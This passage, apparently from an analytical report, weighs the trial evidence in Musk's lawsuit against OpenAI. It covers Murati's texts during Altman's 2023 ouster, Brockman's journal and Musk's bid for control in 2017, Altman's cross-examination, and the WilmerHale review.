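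While Murati was in a meeting with the directors, Altman asked her to "indicate directionally good or bad," adding that Nadella and others were anxious. She replied, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." Altman was asking how the talks were going, and Murati was telling him that his chances were poor, though out of context her reply can look like a judgment on his behavior. The exchange inspired many internet jokes during the trial, according to Newsday (2026).

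Altman asked to join the meeting, and Murati said the board did not want him there. He offered to "just walk away if that helps" and wondered whether the directors were preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. She told him they were convinced he had to go and had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you." He asked why they had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back. She answered that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night and that it would not be her. She called their choice, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, "rando twitch guy." Murati said she hoped Nadella could "help undo this."

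Field puts the "very bad" text at around 2:30 on Monday morning, which cannot be California time if Murati named Shear afterwards. Robison's report of Shear's appointment is timestamped 11:55 p.m. Eastern on Sunday, or 8:55 p.m. in San Francisco, and Shear's own post about taking the job (Shear, 2023) went up at 1:01 a.m. San Francisco time. Murati is unlikely to have been telling Altman the news after that. The exhibit's times may be in UTC, which would put her reply at around 6:30 on Sunday evening and fit her remark that the directors wanted someone in place "tonight." Field's other times for that night may be eight hours off for the same reason.

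The texts also complicate Murati's deposition testimony that the board had not been transparent about firing Altman. According to her own text, the directors had given her their reasons by the time they chose Shear. Her complaint may still be fair if she meant the first two days, or what the directors told everyone else. But from then on, she supported Altman with a good idea of why they had removed him.

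In the messages Field quotes, Murati presents those reasons to Altman as the directors' own. She does not mention that she had given Sutskever screenshots. She may have told Altman at another time, but if not, he was relying on her for news of a decision without knowing how much she had contributed to it.

### The employees' letter

Altman knew about the employees' letter before the directors received it. He texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send it. She told him it "wouldn't matter," because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi."

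This was Murati's impression of the directors, and she was writing to Altman, whom they had fired. It fits Sutskever's recollection that Toner said OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. But directors who believed that Altman should not control AGI might have accepted mass resignations to remove him, even if they cared about them.

In the letter, the employees told the board that its conduct had "made it clear you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI." They objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman" and said they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. Silicon Republic (2023) reported that they also wanted a "qualified" new board.

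Murati's name came first, and the number of signatures then grew quickly. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500, and the version Silicon Republic saw had 599. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). Field gives a final total of more than 750.

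The letter is strong evidence that the directors had lost the staff's support, but weak evidence about Altman's honesty, because few signers could have known what he had told the directors about the startup fund or safety approvals. Employees were also under some pressure to sign. Hundreds were posting hearts online in support of Altman, and anyone who declined to sign on Monday evening was in a tiny minority.

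Murati was an exception because she knew a great deal about the accusations. If Toner is right that Murati showed no interest in telling her team about her part in the firing, most of her colleagues signed the letter without knowing that she, the first name on it, was one of the board's main sources. Some, like Campbell, were trying to save the company and might have signed even if they had known.

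The employees also complained that the board had replaced Murati as interim chief executive "against the best interests of the company." Field found this striking, because Toner testified that Murati had not wanted the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. The two positions are compatible, since Murati could have been reluctant to publicly support the firing and still have thought it reckless to bring in an outsider two days later.

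Murati soon became more hopeful about the letter. On Monday she texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign." When Scott asked whether it was for real this time, she said, "It seems so. Ilya signed our petition." Sutskever wrote publicly that day that he would do everything he could "to reunite the company," Fortune (2023) reported. Sutskever had written the memo and Murati had supplied most of its evidence, so the directors had now lost the support of both.

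### Toner's criticism of Murati

In her deposition, Toner called Murati "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive" after the firing. She said Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner said Murati had a "pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself" and failed to understand this, "either willfully or not."

Toner had good reason to think that Murati's support could have changed the outcome, because Murati was the interim chief executive and the staff listened to her. If she had told them she shared some of the board's concerns, they would have heard an account of the problem from someone they worked with instead of a vague announcement. But Toner was also explaining why her own plan had failed. The directors had put Murati in charge of a company in revolt, and they seem to have counted on her backing without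 making sure of it. Murati was waiting for the board to justify the firing to the staff, which Toner thought Murati could do herself.

By Sunday, Murati was rehiring Altman, reporting to him from the board's meeting and asking Microsoft to intervene, so "passive" describes her poorly. She was also not simply joining the winners, because she kept working for his return after telling him that his prospects were "very bad" and after the directors had decided to replace her. She may have guessed that Altman would prevail, with Microsoft and most of the staff behind him, but the outcome was far from certain on Sunday night.

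Toner's criticism is harder to test for Friday and Saturday. Murati was texting Nadella on Friday, but the messages Field quotes that can be dated are from Sunday and Monday. If Murati hesitated over which side to take, she probably did so on Friday or Saturday.

Another explanation is that Murati was trying to keep OpenAI together. On Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement supporting the whole team, and wrote that it was "very important that we don't lose researchers to Demis or Elon," meaning Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk. This message supports her later testimony that she feared the company's collapse, because it shows she was worried about losing staff to competitors at the time.

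In June 2026, Murati said she had been clear at every point that she needed to provide stability and get the team working again, according to 凤凰网科技. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* reported that she said protecting the mission and the team had made her choices feel obvious. Her conduct may have been less consistent than she described, because the messages support her account from Sunday onwards but do not explain why she had earlier helped Sutskever build a case against Altman.

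Murati may have wanted the board to deal with Altman's management and never expected it to fire him so abruptly. Her direct complaint to him in 2022 fits that reading, but Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time" counts against it. She could also have favored his removal in principle and changed her mind when she saw what it was doing to the company.

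### Microsoft and the new board

By Tuesday 21 November the argument was about who would replace the directors. Altman discussed candidates in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. GeekWire reported the names after a less redacted version of the thread came out at the trial. Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

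That evening Altman proposed a board of Bret Taylor, D'Angelo and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, with himself as chief executive but not a director. Smith thought Summers was "too risky." Altman said he would accept him, adding, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether the Microsoft executives could live with it. Nadella asked if he could call Summers that night.

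Musk's lawyers used the thread as evidence of Microsoft's influence over the charity. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore his suggestions. Altman seems to have asked for the advice, but his last question suggests that he also wanted Microsoft's consent. Nadella publicly welcomed the changes as a first step toward "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance," but his post didn't mention that he had helped vet the candidates.

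The thread also supports McCauley's doubts that the new board would be independent of Altman. The old directors had said that he undermined their supervision, and four days after they fired him he was helping to choose their successors. But he did not get everything he wanted. He gave up his seat until 2024, and D'Angelo, who had voted to remove him, stayed.

### Evidence about the original accusations

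The messages leave little doubt that Murati worked to bring Altman back, but they contain almost no evidence of whether he had lied to her or the directors. None of the published texts discusses a particular incident. Altman did not dispute the board's "reasons" in the exchanges Field quotes, but that is not an admission, since he was asking Murati about the state of the talks.

When he took over, Shear wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before accepting the job and that the directors "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety." He called their reasoning "completely different." This contradicts a theory common at the time that Altman and Sutskever had fallen out over how fast to commercialize AI. Fortune took that theory from anonymous sources quoted by Bloomberg.

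Shear knew the reasons only from what others told him. He was also trying to calm a company in revolt, and assured readers in the same post that the board supported selling OpenAI's models. His statement is consistent with the directors' complaints about GPT-4 Turbo and the three GPT-4 enhancements. Those complaints were about whether Altman had told the truth about safety approvals, which people can dispute even when they agree on safety policy.

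The most useful messages for testing Murati's claim about GPT-4 Turbo were sent before the crisis. The directors had seen screenshots of them before voting but did not quote them in either of their public statements.

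## Greg Brockman on Musk's attempt to control OpenAI

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and Altman's co-defendant, responded to Musk's accusation of betrayal by accusing Musk of betrayal too. He said Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI and had given up on it when the other founders refused. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo called Brockman to the stand on 4 May, partly to question him about his private journal. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy could then question Brockman, her own client, at length that day and the next. The Mendocino Voice (2026) said this let her present OpenAI's whole story in the middle of Musk's case.

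### The negotiations of 2017 and 2018

Most of the events Brockman described took place over about six weeks in August and September 2017. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had concluded that OpenAI needed hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions, for computing power. They discussed a for-profit subsidiary, a merger with Musk's car company Tesla, and the sale of a new cryptocurrency. Brockman testified that Musk favored a for-profit company because a nonprofit would struggle to raise that much, and that Musk wanted to run the company himself. Altman was the only other candidate for chief executive.

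The founders then argued over shares and control. Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk a bare majority and taking 11 percent each, Local News Matters reported. Musk said he deserved a majority because of his business experience. He also said he needed $80 billion to build a city on Mars, according to Cyprus Mail's *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonise Mars* (2026). Brockman said the founders might have agreed on shares, but he did not believe one person should control AGI. He recalled Musk saying that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind should not become the "Dictator of AGI," and said he had come to feel the same about Musk.

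One meeting that August began well. Musk had recently given Teslas to some OpenAI employees, and Sutskever had painted a picture of one to thank him. But when the founders discussed a division of shares that Musk disliked, he said, "I decline," stood up and came quickly around the table. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," Brockman said, as quoted in The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*. Musk instead picked up the painting and walked out, saying he would withhold new funding until they settled the matter. The article also reports that Musk "physically threatened" Brockman, which overstates testimony about what Brockman feared.

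The talks continued after that meeting. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), an OpenAI blog post answering one of Musk's court filings, includes notes of a call in September. According to the notes, Musk wanted to work out "how do we transition from non-profit to something" that was essentially philanthropic but organized as a "B-corp or C-corp." By B-corp the founders meant a public benefit corporation; a C-corp is an ordinary company. Musk added that the nonprofit should "still exist in some form." His lawyers had quoted the philanthropic part but left out the corporate forms. OpenAI chose which notes to publish, but these are strong evidence that Musk supported a for-profit company.

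When the others refused him full control, Musk told them to start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. They said they would continue. Brockman testified that Musk would then resume his donations only if the three men stayed for two years, promised not to recruit OpenAI's staff after leaving, and let him appoint two more directors. They never agreed, and the quarterly donations did not resume.

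Musk probably halted his donations in 2017, although The Mendocino Voice dates the halt to 2018. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury that Musk stopped his $5 million quarterly payments in the middle of the negotiations, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk continued to pay OpenAI's rent until 2020.

By OpenAI's account, Musk spent that autumn arguing that OpenAI could succeed only as part of Tesla. The others refused. In January 2018 he supported raising $10 billion by selling a cryptocurrency, but by the end of the month he had turned against the idea and said OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google." He left the board in February. Brockman called Musk's departure the "end of an era" but said he had mostly felt "relief."

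### Where Zilis and Musk agree and disagree

Shivon Zilis carried messages between Musk and the other founders during these months. Brockman said he and Sutskever called her "Proxy Elon" because Musk was hard to reach. She told the jury she often reported her conversations with the founders to Musk and his aide Sam Teller. She also said the four founders never all agreed on any of the ideas they discussed.

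Zilis confirmed that Musk had proposed making OpenAI a subsidiary of Tesla and that the others had refused, according to Techzine's *Musk wanted Tesla to acquire OpenAI*. Her confirmation supports Brockman's account more strongly than OpenAI's blog post does, because her ties are to Musk, while OpenAI has the same interest in the case as Brockman.

Zilis described the end of the talks as a "weird halfway breakup." The other three accepted the nonprofit but remained interested in a for-profit company, Piedmont Exedra reported. Zilis had told Musk in September 2017 that Brockman and Sutskever were willing to continue with the nonprofit. Musk could have honestly mistaken this for a settled commitment while the two men were still deciding whether to accept his terms.

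Musk agreed that he had asked for a majority stake. He said he expected it to shrink as investors joined, and compared it to his Tesla stake, which had fallen from a majority to about 15 percent. The dispute was over how long he would have kept control.

Reports differ on the size of Musk's proposed board, but all three figures fit a plan in which he kept four seats as the board grew. He would have had a majority at first, with one seat for each of the other founders, and a quarter of the votes at the end. *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (Ortutay, 2026) gives him four of seven seats, while *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (Bloomberg, 2026) gives him four of 12. According to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot* (Luciano-Adams), Molo cited emails about a board of 16 on which Musk would have had 25 percent of the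 influence.

This gives some support to Musk's claim that he wanted only temporary control. But the other founders had no guarantee that the board would ever grow. Brockman said Musk intended to decide for himself when to give up control, and Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract limiting his control.

Musk gave a different reason for the collapse of the talks, saying his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed on previously" and wanted as many shares as possible for themselves. He also said he had stopped donating because he was losing trust in them, whereas Brockman thought Musk was pressuring them to accept his terms. Both explanations could be true, and Brockman's notes from November 2017 suggest another. They record Musk complaining that he had not expected to provide 70 percent of the cash donations.

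### Brockman's stake and his journal

Molo spent much of his time on Brockman's wealth. Brockman confirmed that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion and that he had paid nothing for it. He admitted that he never gave the nonprofit the $100,000 he had pledged in 2015, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake* (2026).

The most damaging evidence came from Brockman's journal, which runs to about a hundred typed pages for the six weeks of negotiations alone. Musk's lawyers obtained it in pretrial discovery. Brockman called it a "stream of thought" in which he sometimes contradicted himself. He was not trying to persuade anyone when he wrote it, so it is better evidence of his feelings than the texts from the 2023 crisis, but an entry may record a passing thought rather than a decision.

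In one 2017 entry, written while he was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms or part ways with him, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He told the jury that the entry expressed frustration, not a plan, and that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo asked whether he had given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit, and Brockman eventually conceded that he had not. Wang reported that Savitt called such questions "theatrical grandstanding."

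The entry shows that Brockman was thinking about getting rich while helping to run a charity. It does not show that he promised Musk anything, and he could have wanted both the money and the mission. How bad it looks depends partly on when he wrote it. Local News Matters places it in August 2017, during the talks about a for-profit company. Luciano-Adams reports that Brockman wrote it six days after telling Musk he wanted to keep raising money for the nonprofit, which would make him look much less sincere.

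An entry from 6 November 2017 comes closer to supporting Musk's claim of betrayal. Brockman wrote that he and his colleagues "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit," because if they set up a B-corp three months later, "then it was a lie." Molo used the entry to suggest that the founders were secretly planning to abandon a commitment. The longer extract that OpenAI published supports a more charitable reading. Brockman and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand that they commit to the nonprofit, and Brockman seems to have been arguing against making a promise they might break.

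Other lines in the entry are harder to explain away. Brockman wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out." He expected a "very nasty fight" if they turned OpenAI into a for-profit, and thought Musk would "correctly" say that "we weren't honest with him in the end." Brockman was predicting what Musk could fairly say later rather than admitting to a past lie, but the entry shows he thought Musk did not fully understand what they wanted. OpenAI maintains that they had told Musk and his staff they preferred a B-corp.

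Brockman also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt." He testified that he meant voting Musk off the board, which he had been considering. That explanation fits the line about wanting Musk out, but Brockman also wrote about the conversion. Musk resigned rather than being voted off, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm a year later. Documents that Eddy showed Zilis indicate that Musk knew about the new company, considered investing and declined, saying he was "supportive in spirit."

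In January 2018, two months after the November entry, Brockman emailed Musk and others that the moral high ground was "our best tool" and that OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit to keep it. The email was weaker than a promise, but Musk could reasonably have found it reassuring. Xu (2026) reported that Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

### Musk's settlement message

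On 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, Musk messaged Brockman to ask whether OpenAI was interested in settling. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. According to OpenAI's filing, Musk replied that by the end of the week "you and Sam will be the most hated men in America." Newsday (2026) noted that the filing described the exchange but did not include the messages.

OpenAI's lawyers called the reply a threat and asked to present it through Brockman's testimony. Gonzalez Rogers refused because they should have raised it while Musk was on the stand, so the jury could not consider it as evidence of his motives. The reply suggests that Musk expected the trial to damage Altman and Brockman publicly and was willing to use that as leverage, though he could also have believed his accusations.

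### Altman's part in the dispute

Brockman's testimony helped Altman's defense by giving the jury a reason to think that Musk objected to losing control of OpenAI, not to its making profits. Musk answered that he had never opposed for-profit AI companies, only turning a charity into one. The testimony also helped the defense by showing that Musk had known about for-profit plans since 2017, which later became important to whether he had sued in time.

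None of this answers the former directors' complaints about what Altman told the board, but the journal does contain some evidence about his dealings with Musk. In September 2017 Altman wrote to Musk that he was enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. According to the notes for 6 November, he told Brockman and Sutskever that if they would not be happy with the nonprofit, "let's figure out the b-corp," and discussed what to do if they did not want Musk involved. He also said he would like Musk to stay on the board and wanted to avoid a "war." Altman was more open to a for-profit company in private than his message to Musk suggested, though he may have meant what he wrote in September and become more flexible afterwards.

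Brockman was also not a neutral judge of the contest between Musk and Altman. He accepted a free Tesla from Musk in 2017, though he believed Musk was trying to influence him. That same year, Altman gave him about $10 million of equity in a company that held the assets of Altman's family office, Luciano-Adams reported. Brockman denied concealing the equity from Musk and said it had been hard to get time with him. Brockman still holds 1 percent of Altman's family fund and shares in two startups that Altman has backed.

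## Altman's testimony and the witnesses who supported him

Altman testified on 12 May and supported Brockman's account of Musk's attempt to control OpenAI. He denied trying to deceive the board but said little about most of the incidents his former colleagues had described. Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026) reported that he testified for about four hours and seemed jittery at first but soon settled. Musk had testified over three days and sometimes lost his temper.

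### His account of OpenAI and Musk

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt began by asking Altman to respond to the charge that he had stolen a charity. "It feels difficult to even wrap my head around that framing," Altman said, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said OpenAI's founders had created one of the world's largest charities. Its programs now include work on Alzheimer's disease and on protecting people as AI advances.

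Altman said the for-profit arm was the only way to pay for enough computing power. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman and Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable donors after Musk stopped his quarterly donations, but OpenAI needed hundreds of millions and later billions. On cross-examination, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo suggested that donations could have been enough, and noted that Stanford University had raised more than $3 billion in a year. Altman replied that he could not have done anything to get "much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit."

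Neither comparison settles the question. Stanford is a long-established university, so its fundraising is weak evidence of what a young research lab could have raised. The $200 billion Altman cited is the value of the nonprofit's shares, which the nonprofit could not easily spend. When Molo asked why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time employees, Altman said it lacked "access to assets and the ability to make grants until very recently," according to the Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026).

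Altman testified that Musk first wanted 90 percent of the for-profit arm's shares in the 2017 negotiations. Musk later lowered the figure, "but it always was a majority," Altman said (Hairsine, 2026, *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*). Wang reported that Altman did not believe Musk would eventually give up control, because in Altman's experience with startups, leaders rarely give up power over a successful company.

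Altman also objected on principle, saying the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI. He described a "particularly hair-raising moment" when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. As Altman remembered it, Musk said he had not thought about it much, but maybe control should pass to his children. Axios reported that Musk wanted his children to inherit control, which makes a tentative reply, recalled by Altman more than eight years later, sound like a firm demand.

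Molo tried to show that Altman had wanted power too. He asked whether Altman had been "fixated" on becoming chief executive, and showed him the September 2017 email in which Brockman and Sutskever questioned his motives and asked about his "political goals." Altman explained that he had been thinking of running for governor of California. He could want to be chief executive and still sincerely object to Musk, since a chief executive whom a board can dismiss has less power than a majority owner. But Altman now sits on the board that would have to dismiss him. When Molo asked whether he would ever fire himself, Altman eventually said, "I have no current plans to do so."

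Altman testified that Musk left OpenAI in 2018 because he had lost confidence in it. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman cited a December 2018 email in which Musk said OpenAI had no chance of mattering against Google's DeepMind without a complete overhaul. Altman said morale improved after Musk left. According to Tech Brew's *Altman's day in court*, Musk had insisted on ranking researchers by their accomplishments and taking "a chainsaw through a bunch" of them.

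Altman said of OpenAI's charity, "Mr. Musk did try to kill it, I guess twice." Musk's lawyer objected and the judge struck the remark from the record, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, so the jury was not supposed to consider it. Ruwitch quoted the remark without mentioning the ruling.

Altman denied that anyone had promised Musk that OpenAI would avoid a for-profit arm. His denial got some support later that day, when OpenAI played recorded testimony from Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, who said he had not heard of any conditions on Musk's donations. Teller had no obvious reason to help Altman, though Musk could have discussed conditions with the founders without telling Teller.

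### "Are you completely trustworthy?"

Molo opened his cross-examination with that question. Altman said, "I believe so." When Molo asked if he didn't know, he replied, "I'll just amend my answer to yes," according to Harrison Dupré, in *Sam Altman Faces Nightmare Questions in Cross-Examination*. Asked whether he always told the truth, he said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not." He said he did not think he had misled people he did business with, but could not answer for what they thought.

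These exchanges are weak evidence either way. Almost everyone has lied at some time, and a witness who claimed otherwise would have been less believable.

Molo then listed people who had called Altman dishonest, including Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Robertson and Lopatto reported that he also named Dario and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Hairsine counted seven former OpenAI officials in all. As the list grew, Judge Gonzalez Rogers reminded the jury that "lawyers' questions are not evidence," Daily Journal reported. She also stopped Molo when he tried to bring up *The New Yorker*'s investigation of Altman.

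OpenAI's lawyers complained in a later brief about "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations," according to Tech Brew. The complaint was reasonable about critics who had not testified, because the jury could not judge the basis for their opinions, but not about the four former colleagues who had given evidence under oath.

Altman said he was not aware of what those four had said but did not agree with it. On that basis he could reject the general accusation of dishonesty but not rebut the details. When Molo asked about McCauley's phrase "toxic culture of lying," Altman answered, "I'm not aware of it in those words," and asked to see the testimony. He may have been right about the wording, because reports of what McCauley said differ.

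Parts of McCauley's deposition had been public for months, and the jury had watched her video five days earlier, so Altman and his lawyers had time to prepare a fuller reply. He may have been unwilling to accept Molo's summary of evidence he had not watched.

### His answers to the former colleagues

Altman told the jury, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," and said he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" between him and the directors. In press accounts of his testimony, he specifically addressed only one of the main accusations, the one about the startup fund.

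Altman was asked about accusations that he had lied about safety processes, according to KTVU. This was the closest reported question to the GPT-4 Turbo safety review. He denied being dishonest, but the coverage doesn't show him explaining what the lawyer Jason Kwon had told him about the review, in the conversation Murati had not heard. If Altman had misunderstood Kwon, he could have said so. He could also have pointed out that, by Murati's own account, the review took place.

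Altman's talk of misunderstandings does not fit the launch of ChatGPT very well, because Toner and Zilis said he had not told them about it. He denied that he meant to deceive the board, but he apparently neither disputed nor explained the omission.

The only point Altman disputed about the startup fund was what he stood to gain from it. He did not claim to have told the directors that he owned it.

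"Misunderstanding" is a more plausible answer to the accusation that Altman misquoted McCauley during the dispute over Toner's research paper. No press account reports Altman giving this explanation or Molo asking for one. Molo asked several questions about McCauley but used her sweeping remark about OpenAI's culture, although the alleged misquotation would have been a stronger basis for his questions.

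Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," including contradictory statements to executives. In response, Altman disagreed with Molo's characterization and said there had been a "breakdown of trust" and "a big difference of opinion" between him and the board. Molo complained that this did not answer his question. It also did not address Murati, who was not a director and had complained that Altman said different things to different people.

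Later Molo asked Altman whether he was someone who told people what they wanted to hear, "whether they're true or not." Daily Journal reports no answer. Altman also had to explain a similar exchange with Musk. In 2022, after reports that Microsoft might invest more in OpenAI, Musk texted him that the situation felt like "a bait and switch." Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad." He told the jury that he was only trying to calm Musk down.

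That explanation helped Altman on the legal claims, because it made the text look less like an admission that OpenAI had wronged Musk. But the behavior it described was also close to the habit Murati had described. Most people have soothed an angry friend or donor with words they only half meant, so one text is poor proof of a pattern, but the jury could check this one against Altman's own explanation. Molo next asked about the part of the exchange that concerned offering Musk shares. "You offered him a bribe?" he said, and OpenAI's lawyers objected.

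The coverage doesn't mention Altman being asked about the GPT-4 test in India or the three GPT-4 enhancements. Both lawyers may have preferred to stay general. Specific questions would have let Altman offer an innocent explanation for each incident, while specific answers could have led the jury back to the screenshots and approval records. As a result, jurors heard detailed accusations and a mostly general denial from Altman.

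### Why he thought the board fired him

Altman called the ouster an "incredible betrayal" that was "very public" and "very painful," Wang reported. He said the directors had given him little explanation beyond the claim that he had not been candid with them. Molo repeatedly raised that claim. Altman answered, "I do have doubts that was the full reason," and added that the directors had "asked me to come back the next morning."

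In a message that Sunday, Altman asked Murati why the directors had been saying all weekend that they wanted him back, which gives his account some support. But staff and investors were pressing the directors to reinstate him, so the directors could have discussed his return while still distrusting him. An invitation to return would therefore not mean that they had invented their reason for firing him.

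Altman said he was so upset that he almost didn't return, but was "willing to run back into a burning building to try to save it." He insisted that the old directors leave and wanted a new board that was "stable" and "would work with me." Few chief executives would have agreed to return to the same board after such a firing, but Altman was asking for cooperative supervisors after the old ones had accused him of obstructing their supervision.

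### Bret Taylor and other witnesses from OpenAI

Bret Taylor, who has chaired OpenAI's board since the ouster, testified on 11 and 12 May. He told the jury he was surprised when a group led by Musk's company xAI bid for the nonprofit in February 2025, six months after Musk filed his federal lawsuit. He found the proposal for for-profit investors to acquire the nonprofit "contradictory to the spirit of the lawsuit."

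OpenAI needed a witness like Taylor, who could testify about receiving the offer himself. Swift reported that the judge had said she would strike testimony about the bid from Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, because Birchall had no personal knowledge of it. The bid makes it harder to believe that Musk objected in principle to investors acquiring the charity's assets, but it has no bearing on whether Altman was honest with the old board.

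Taylor also described the present board. According to Courthouse News, the nonprofit has eight directors, including Altman, and all of them except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sit on the board of the for-profit company. This overlap gives the nonprofit's directors direct access to information about the company, which their predecessors often lacked, but it also means that seven of them have to supervise a company they help direct.

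Taylor had an interest in defending Altman. In 2024 he had announced that the directors unanimously considered Altman and Brockman "the right leaders for OpenAI," so proof of serious dishonesty would have cast doubt on his own judgment. He joined the board after the firing and had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman had told Toner, McCauley or Zilis, so his good opinion of Altman was evidence only of how Altman had dealt with the new board. The judge also limited questions about the 2025 restructuring because it happened after Musk sued, and Taylor therefore had little chance to defend the new board's largest decision.

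Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, testified after Altman. He said it had "not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," and that about 200 people worked on safety there, KTVU reported. This partly countered Rosie Campbell's testimony about the closure of two safety teams. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, after the Superalignment team had closed and long after the disputed GPT-4 approvals. As head of the safety committee, he was also assessing work he oversaw.

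The next day Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist," supported Altman's description of Musk. Achiam recalled a staff meeting about Musk's departure in February 2018, at which Musk seemed to want to race toward AGI because he feared someone else would get there first and misuse it. Achiam said that when he told Musk this was unsafe, Musk "snapped and called me a jackass." Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a jackass-shaped trophy with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety." Achiam described what he had seen himself, but he also owned more than $50 million of OpenAI shares. His story was about Musk's attitude to safety and did not help the jury decide whether Altman had lied.

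### Satya Nadella's view of the firing

Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified the day before Altman. He said he had no warning of the firing and thought somebody on the board should have told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. He called the episode "amateur city" and said he could not get a clear answer when he asked directors for their reasons.

Windows Central's *It was sort of amateur city* reported that Nadella believed jealousy was the reason for Altman's firing. The fuller quotation in The American Bazaar is less definite, with Nadella saying he felt there must have been "some jealousies or communications or what have you." He was guessing because the directors had not explained the firing to him. He knew first-hand how badly they had communicated with Microsoft, but not whether Altman had been candid with them. The directors had told Murati their reasons by Sunday, so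 Nadella's failure to get an answer does not mean they had none.

Nadella also testified that Musk never complained to him about Microsoft's investments, though "we have each other's phone numbers." In 2016, Musk had emailed Nadella to thank him for Microsoft's support of OpenAI. This evidence helped Microsoft because the claim against it depended on what the company knew.

Musk sent Altman the "bait and switch" text about the partnership in 2022, so Windows Central was wrong to suggest that he began complaining about it only after he sued. His silence toward Nadella is better evidence that Microsoft didn't know about his objections than that he had none.

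Microsoft was a defendant and had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so Nadella had strong reasons to defend the partnership and Altman's return. He admitted that a mass departure of employees would have been "obviously bad for Microsoft." He denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman and said he had wanted to stabilize OpenAI, Wang reported. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff argued outside court that Nadella had been "instrumental" in the reinstatement. Both descriptions fit the text messages, in which Nadella offered advice about a new board after Altman invited it.

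### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's ouster. WilmerHale's lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The old directors had investigated much less before they fired him, so the review could have resolved some of the disputes that came up at trial.

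WilmerHale concluded that the old board had fired Altman because trust between them had broken down. It found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It also criticized the directors for acting quickly, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to address the board's concerns.

Altman's supporters could cite the finding that his conduct did not require the board to remove him, but conduct that does not require removal can still justify it. The summary contains no finding on whether Altman lied about GPT-4 Turbo or in any other incident.

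WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. McCauley's reasons for the firing, however, included several disputes about safety approvals. Both accounts could be true if the directors were worried that Altman had misled them about the approvals, rather than that the products were dangerous. But the summary does not mention the disputes.

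Another reason for caution about the review is that Altman had helped choose the new board that commissioned it, though D'Angelo's presence on the board gave the old directors' view some representation. When OpenAI announced the results, Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024).

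OpenAI has never published a full report, and there may not be one in writing. OODA Loop said the lawyers had submitted a report, but *Investigative report labels OpenAI's Sam Altman a sociopath* says *The New Yorker* found in 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report. Six insiders told the magazine that this was meant to keep the accusations about Altman's integrity from becoming public. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings to the committee but no written report, which fits the magazine's account but does not establish the motive.

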